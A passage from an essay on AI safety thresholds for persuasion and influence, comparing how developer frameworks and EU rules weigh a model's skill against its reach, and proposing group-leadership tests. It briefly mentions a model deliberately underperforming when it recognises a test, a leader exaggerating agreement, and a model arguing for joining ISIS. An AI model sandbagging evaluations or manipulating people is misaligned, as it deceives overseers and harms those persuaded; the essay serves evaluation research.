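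The product cap also treats skill and numbers as substitutes, which sometimes they are not. Garicano quotes Rosen's remark that a series of mediocre singers doesn't add up to one outstanding performance. Likewise, a thousand clumsy attempts to win over a head of state may achieve less than a single good one, particularly if the first clumsy attempt makes the rest impossible.

**Each harm has its own curve.** The next table gives the largest reach that stays within each limit, assuming people decide independently and nobody reports. Here *p* is the chance of the act the harm requires.

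| *p* | Fewer than 1,000 votes changed | Chance of one helper below 10% | Chance of fifty people below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1,000,000 | 105 | About 41,000 |
| 2% | About 50,000 | 5 | About 2,060 |
| 20% | About 5,000 | 0 | About 210 |

When *p* is small, each column is close to a product cap, which limits *N* × *p* to about 1,000 for votes, 41 for the group and 0.1 for the helper. In the simplest case, then, the curves amount to a separate product cap for each harm, using the right *p* for that harm. They differ more from product caps when *p* is high, when *p* changes with reach, when people respond alike, or when someone may report the approach.

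The curves classify all three models correctly and also show when growth alone would make a model too dangerous. The public assistant would have passed with 900,000 users, so its developer should have reassessed it before it reached a million, even if the model had not changed.

But the curves are only as accurate as the numbers used to draw them. If testers measured the adviser's *p* for serious risks as 0.3% instead of 3%, its chance of finding a helper would appear to be 3%, and it would pass. The debate coach could also be more dangerous than it looks, because each of the 200 students it persuades might persuade five friends, bringing the total to 1,200 changed votes. Testers also can't draw a curve for a harm that nobody has thought of.

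Even so, a separate curve for each harm is the best of the four rules, because it is the only one that can exclude the adviser and the public assistant without excluding the debate coach. A developer should apply every relevant curve, meet the strictest, and use the highest value of *p* consistent with the test results instead of the average.

For rare acts, that highest value can be far above zero even when every participant refuses. If all 1,000 people in a test refuse a serious request, *p* could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model could reach only 35 people if the chance of finding at least one helper must stay below 10%. To clear a model to reach a million people by this method, a developer would need about 28 million participants, all of whom refuse.

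## What do safety frameworks measure now, and what test would fill the gap?

A danger threshold for influence needs a measure of the model's skill at influencing people and a count of the people it can reach. A safety framework is the rules a developer uses to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. The best-known frameworks either measure this skill or set no threshold for it. Some European laws count users, but none combines that count with a measure of how persuasive the model is.

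### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

The most specific rule comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1 came out on 17 April and was still the newest edition in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). The company sets critical capability levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without added protections. A model reaches harmful manipulation level 1 if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company calls this level exploratory.

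Most of that definition concerns skill. Its reference to severe harm indirectly brings in the number of people influenced, because changing a few people's minds seldom causes severe harm, but the company gives no figure and no method for combining that number with skill. It considers the size of the deployment only after a model has reached the level, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and accepts that a small private release may be much safer than a large public one. It treats a model that reaches no level as safe enough to release without this step, so a model with modest skill and millions of users could pass before anyone had considered its reach (*N*).

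Having more users doesn't trigger a new test either. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model if its abilities have increased enough to undermine the original reasons for releasing it. Monitoring after release might reveal a problem, but the framework doesn't set a number of users that triggers a reassessment.

The company recommends only moderately strict security for models at this level, partly because it expects manipulation to cause harm slowly enough for society to defend itself. This judgement also depends on reach, since it is plausible for a campaign that holds a few dozen conversations a day but less so for one that holds hundreds of thousands.

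### What Google DeepMind's tests measure

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of harm that manipulation can cause. Process harms occur when a model bypasses someone's reasoning, whatever the result. Outcome harms are what results, such as lost money, injury or damage to democracy. The framework covers outcome harms, and the company chose to test areas where its experts thought severe outcome harms were least unlikely.

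Google DeepMind (2026) tested one model on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Researchers asked participants what they believed, then randomly assigned each person to an AI explicitly steered towards manipulation, an AI with less explicit steering, or a comparison without AI. Afterwards they measured beliefs again and gave participants a chance to act on them. Google DeepMind distinguishes efficacy (whether manipulation works) from propensity (how often the model attempts it).

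Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model changed beliefs more than the comparison without AI did. The maximum odds ratio was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. This was below the alert threshold, which is meant to warn that a model may soon reach the critical capability level, but the card does not give the threshold's value.

An odds ratio can't be converted into per-relationship skill (*p*) without knowing how many people would change their minds without AI. If 50% would, an odds ratio of 3.6 raises that to 78%. If only 2% would, the same ratio raises that to about 7%. Even the smaller increase means about 48,000 more people change their minds for every million conversations. A developer who wanted outsiders to judge the danger would have to publish the underlying percentages as well as the ratio.

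Other developers also test for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it among the model's potentially dangerous abilities, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Google's coverage has grown from a short entry in a table of results to about 15 pages in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), including testing by independent groups.

### OpenAI drops persuasion and brings part of it back

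In its first *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four main dangers, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously, and graded each from low to critical. The lower grades for persuasion compared the model with human writing of different quality, while a critical grade meant the model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The grades measured only skill, so a model as persuasive as an average news article got the same grade whether it reached a thousand people or a billion.

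In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a sharper focus on the most important risks and dropped persuasion as a category. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the company's explanation that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk.

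Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was treating persuasion as mundane and reversible, and doubted that it would stay that way. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues gives OpenAI's view some support, since most of the AI's effect on attitudes had faded within ten months. But whether the harm is reversible depends on what people do while they are persuaded. An election result stands even if the voters later return to their old views, and a coup may too.

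OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), the company applied the framework to its Astra model and could not rule out critical cyber abilities.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet Californian and European rules, does cover manipulation, and lists influence operations and election interference among the risks. It sets three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. The company says its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

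Monitoring is useful because a developer can see reach only once people are using the model. Ten thousand conversations that share the same hidden instructions might each look harmless but look suspicious together. However, monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun, which may be too late in the last week before an election, and OpenAI can't monitor a stolen copy of a model. Monitoring also can't support an inability argument, because it shows what people are doing with a model, not what the model is capable of.

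### Anthropic and the European rules

The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and for automating AI research. Anthropic acknowledged that very persuasive models could be dangerous but left persuasion out of the policy's commitments because it thought the ability was not yet understood well enough.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to covering both skill and reach. Developers who sign it agree to assess harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That description covers a public assistant that changes many votes and an adviser that wins over one official. The Code also lists the number of users as a source of risk for developers to consider. But developers define their own tiers of danger,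 which must be based on capabilities, and the Code has no formula for deciding what level of skill is too dangerous for a given number of people.

Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Commission uses this and other criteria to decide whether a model poses systemic risk, including the computing power used in training, benchmark results and the number of registered users. If it does, extra duties apply, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

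This number measures commercial importance better than it measures influence. One business user might be a bank whose chatbot talks to 5 million customers, while 10,000 others might use the model only to sort invoices. The EU's Digital Services Act counts people more directly. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks, including those to elections and public debate. That threshold measures the size of a service's audience but not how well its AI persuades.

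| Rule | Does skill or reach trigger it? | How it treats the other |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, manipulation level 1 | Mainly skill | Considers the size of the release after a model reaches the level |
| OpenAI, first framework | Skill | Left reach out |
| OpenAI, current frameworks | Neither, as there is no level for manipulation | Monitors use after release |
| Anthropic, 2024 policy | Neither, as there was no level for persuasion | None |
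| EU Code of Practice | Both are part of the assessment | Leaves the threshold to the developer |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Either can count | Treats them as separate criteria |
| Digital Services Act | Reach | Does not measure persuasiveness |

### Thresholds that already include scale

Developers consider scale when they set thresholds for other dangers. OpenAI places a model in its second cyber tier if it helps small organisations by "removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One of its examples is a model that can increase the volume of existing cyberattacks. The larger volume matters even if the attacks are no cleverer than a skilled human's.

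A similar rule for influence could place a model in the tier if it let a small group hold as many tailored conversations as a national campaign, with about the same success in each.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research likewise compares a model with a team. A model meets it if it can do the work of any of Google's teams working to improve AI, at about the same total cost. The company could compare a model's influence with that of a paid campaign organisation in the same way. These precedents make it harder to argue that scale doesn't belong in a capability threshold. There is no agreed test for influence yet, but a study of human leadership offers a good starting point.

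### How Weidmann, Xu and Deming measured leadership

Weidmann and colleagues wanted a cheaper way to find good managers. They had 249 people each lead six teams of people and six teams of AI agents based on GPT-4o, with three followers per team. About half the leaders started with people and the others with AI, so that practice would not favour either version of the test.

The teams solved hidden-profile puzzles, in which no member has enough information to find the answer alone. In one puzzle, the team had to identify a rare fish and the virus making it ill, choosing from five options for each. Every member had eight clues. Some ruled out an option, such as a clue that the fish lacked the spots of one species, while others were true but useless. Everyone knew half the clues, and only one person knew each of the rest.

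Followers could talk to the leader but not to one another. The leader had to question them within a time limit, combine their clues and divide 100 percentage points among the options. If the clues ruled out three options, the best answer gave 50 points to each of the other two.

Random assignment to new teams kept leaders from scoring well merely because they had good followers. The researchers also tested everyone's individual skills beforehand and used the results to predict each team's score. Leaders whose human teams repeatedly beat the predictions were probably adding something themselves. Of the 0.65 standard deviations that a good leader added to a team's score, about 0.55 remained after the researchers controlled for the leader's intelligence, typing speed and skill at solving such puzzles alone.

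The correlation between leading AI agents well and leading people well was 0.81 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.88) after correcting for the noise in measuring leadership with six puzzles, and 0.67 without that correction. Adjusting for individual skills lowered the corrected correlation to 0.69.

The best leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their followers and said "we" more often. How much they wrote made no clear difference. But the AI's advantage over coached debaters depended on writing at length and quickly, so a persuasion test might not reveal that a model is a mediocre leader.

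### Putting a model in the leader's place

Researchers would test an AI leader by giving the model the leader's role and keeping people as followers. An inability argument has to be based on the best the model could do, so the model should have as many instances as it needs, with shared memory and a central planner. Human leaders would do the same puzzles for comparison, some alone and some with deputies.

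The test also needs groups with no leader. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) compared three styles of leadership in small teams of AI agents with a simple vote on the agents' first answers. Leadership improved accuracy in only 2 of 36 comparisons. Kwak suggests that a leader helps only if the team's first majority answer is often wrong, the team can find the right answer, and ordinary discussion would not find it anyway. If a group can solve the test puzzle by voting, even a good leader would appear to add nothing.

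The number of followers would then rise in steps, such as 3, 30 and 300, with the same time limit at each step. Suppose a puzzle lasts 20 minutes and each follower needs two minutes of conversation. A human who can handle three chats at once could question 30 followers, which is everyone in a group of 30. If eight people in a group of 300 each hold one of the eight decisive clues, the human would find fewer than one of those clues on average. An AI could question all 300, but would then have to pick the eight decisive clues out of 1,200 private ones.

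Half the groups should have only private channels, and half should also have a public channel that everyone can read. In the puzzle above, a public channel might help the human more than the AI, because the human could ask everyone whose clue ruled out an option to send it in, and soon have all eight. If the public channel eliminated the AI's advantage, that advantage would have come from holding many conversations at once rather than from better leadership. The puzzles for large groups should therefore include clues that are uninformative on their own, so that a leader can't collect them with a single announcement.

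Pooling clues is only one part of leadership, and followers in a hidden-profile puzzle risk nothing by cooperating. A second task could add that risk. Each follower would get £2 to keep or put into a common fund. If at least 60% contribute, each contributor gets £5. Otherwise, contributors lose their money. A follower who cares only about money should contribute if the chance of success is above 40%. Followers on a public channel can see one another's promises, while those on private channels must rely on what the leader tells them about the others' plans. The researchers could also record how often each leader exaggerated the number of people who had agreed.

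### Reading the curve

The researchers would plot each leader's results against the number of followers. The figures below are invented, and are for the number of followers who do what the leader asks at the agreed time.

| Followers | Human leader | AI leader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 15 | 18 |
| 300 | 20 | 150 |

The AI and the human tie in the first row. The danger threshold depends on the part of the curve that matches the number of people the model could reach in deployment. For a model that only a small office uses, that part is somewhere between the first two rows. If the model is open to the public and the feared plan needs 50 people, the last row matters most, because the AI has enough people in that row and the human does not.

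The slope between the last two points also matters, because many deployments are larger than any experiment. Here the AI's result grows about eightfold when the number of followers grows tenfold. If that continued, its result with 3,000 followers would be about 1,250 people. The human's result hardly grows, which suggests that the human has run out of time. If the AI's curve also levelled off after 30 followers, that would be some evidence that a wider release adds little danger of this kind. Before relying on that evidence, the developer should find out why the curve levelled off, because better software might easily fix poor summaries between instances but might not fix a lack of trust among followers.

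Testing large groups is expensive but feasible. The sample size is the number of groups, so 25 groups of 300 (7,500 people) would estimate the average group score with a standard error of about 0.2 standard deviations. Paying everyone £12 an hour for half an hour would cost £45,000. Testing a human and an AI leader, each with and without a public channel, would make four conditions and cost £180,000.

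### Can simulated followers replace people?

AI followers would make the test much cheaper. Weidmann and colleagues' test cost $23 per participant with AI followers, compared with $114 with human followers, and the AI version didn't require bringing a group together at the same time. Thousands of simulated followers could be available within minutes.

The correlation of 0.81 is encouraging, but it means only that the two versions rank human leaders in a similar order. That isn't enough for a safety case, because a threshold depends on the level of performance, and two tests can rank everybody identically while one gives much higher scores. The correlation also comes from human leaders with three followers, and nobody knows whether it would hold for an AI leader or for a group of 300.

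Leaders who expressed more positive feelings did better with human teams, but there was no robust link with teams of AI followers. Skill at reading emotions also mattered slightly less with AI followers, though that difference could be chance. If a model leads people partly through warmth or flattery, a test with AI followers would probably understate its ability, which is more dangerous than overstating it.

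The test could also overstate any leader's power if the followers comply too easily, as Agachan and colleagues' agents may have done. A model that leads copies of itself might use phrasing that works especially well on them. Using followers from several developers would reduce this problem.

Simulated followers are also too much alike, so one argument might persuade all of them or none. Weidmann and colleagues did not try to reproduce the variety of human behaviour. Researchers could give each agent a different personality and history, but they would need data from real groups to check whether the variety was realistic.

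Researchers can sensibly use simulated followers to extend a curve they have already measured with people. They could run the test with 3, 30 and 300 followers, using people in one version and simulations in the other. If the results agreed at all three sizes, the simulation would offer some guidance about 3,000. If they disagreed, the human results should set the threshold. A simulation could also give an early warning, since a model that can't organise even compliant agents is unlikely to organise people who argue, lose interest and leave.

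### Limits on testing harmful influence

Fish puzzles and £2 stakes are harmless, but the catastrophes in a safety case involve crime, violence or the seizure of power. No researcher can ethically test how many of 300 people an AI could recruit for a real crime. Even a staged crime could leave participants distressed by what they had agreed to do, and the most vulnerable people would probably be the most likely to agree.

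Researchers can tell participants afterwards what happened, as Google DeepMind does in its manipulation experiments. But a false belief may survive the explanation, especially if the person has already repeated it to friends. Getting proper consent is also difficult, because it requires telling people they will be manipulated, which puts them on their guard. Researchers could compromise by warning participants that some of the information may be misleading, without saying which part. In group experiments, followers can also mislead or pressure one another, and anyone who quits changes the task for everyone else.

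One way to avoid these problems is to test the model's willingness instead of its success. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes a test that records whether a model attempts harmful persuasion when asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, produced arguments for joining ISIS. Such a test helps check a developer's safeguards, but it is irrelevant to an inability argument, which already assumes that the model will try.

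That leaves harmless requests of increasing difficulty. The AI might ask followers to give up a few minutes, then part of their payment, then a free evening for a dull task. If its success rate fell steeply with each step, serious requests would probably succeed much less often than the hardest of these. The researchers would have to guess how much less, and a developer should use a cautious guess.

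### What a low score would mean

If a model scores below the threshold with 300 followers, that is good evidence that the model, with the tools it had in the test, could not lead 300 strangers through that kind of task in that amount of time. The result provides little evidence about what the model could do over a year with people who rely on it every day, or about its influence on one head of state.

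A low score can also come from a poor test. Better memory or planning software might raise it, and a model that recognised the test might do badly on purpose. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. To argue that a model lacks an ability, the developer therefore has to show that several serious attempts to improve the model's performance also failed.

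The test has to give the model access to people, because otherwise a low score may reflect only a lack of opportunity. For example, two models might each have led no more than a dozen people outside testing. When tested with 300 followers, the first loses track of who agreed to what, while the second leads them well but is normally available to only 12 of its developer's engineers. Only the first model's result supports an inability argument. If the second model is safe, it is because its access is restricted, so the case for its safety is what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument.

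Limited access can still be a sound reason to release a model, but the developer must then show that the limit will hold. The engineers might forward the model's messages to others, a later product might connect it to millions of customers, or somebody might steal its weights. Google DeepMind wants stronger security for models at its critical levels because a thief could remove the safeguards. A thief could also ignore the limit on users, but a model that couldn't lead 300 people before the theft still couldn't afterward, at least until somebody improved the software around it.
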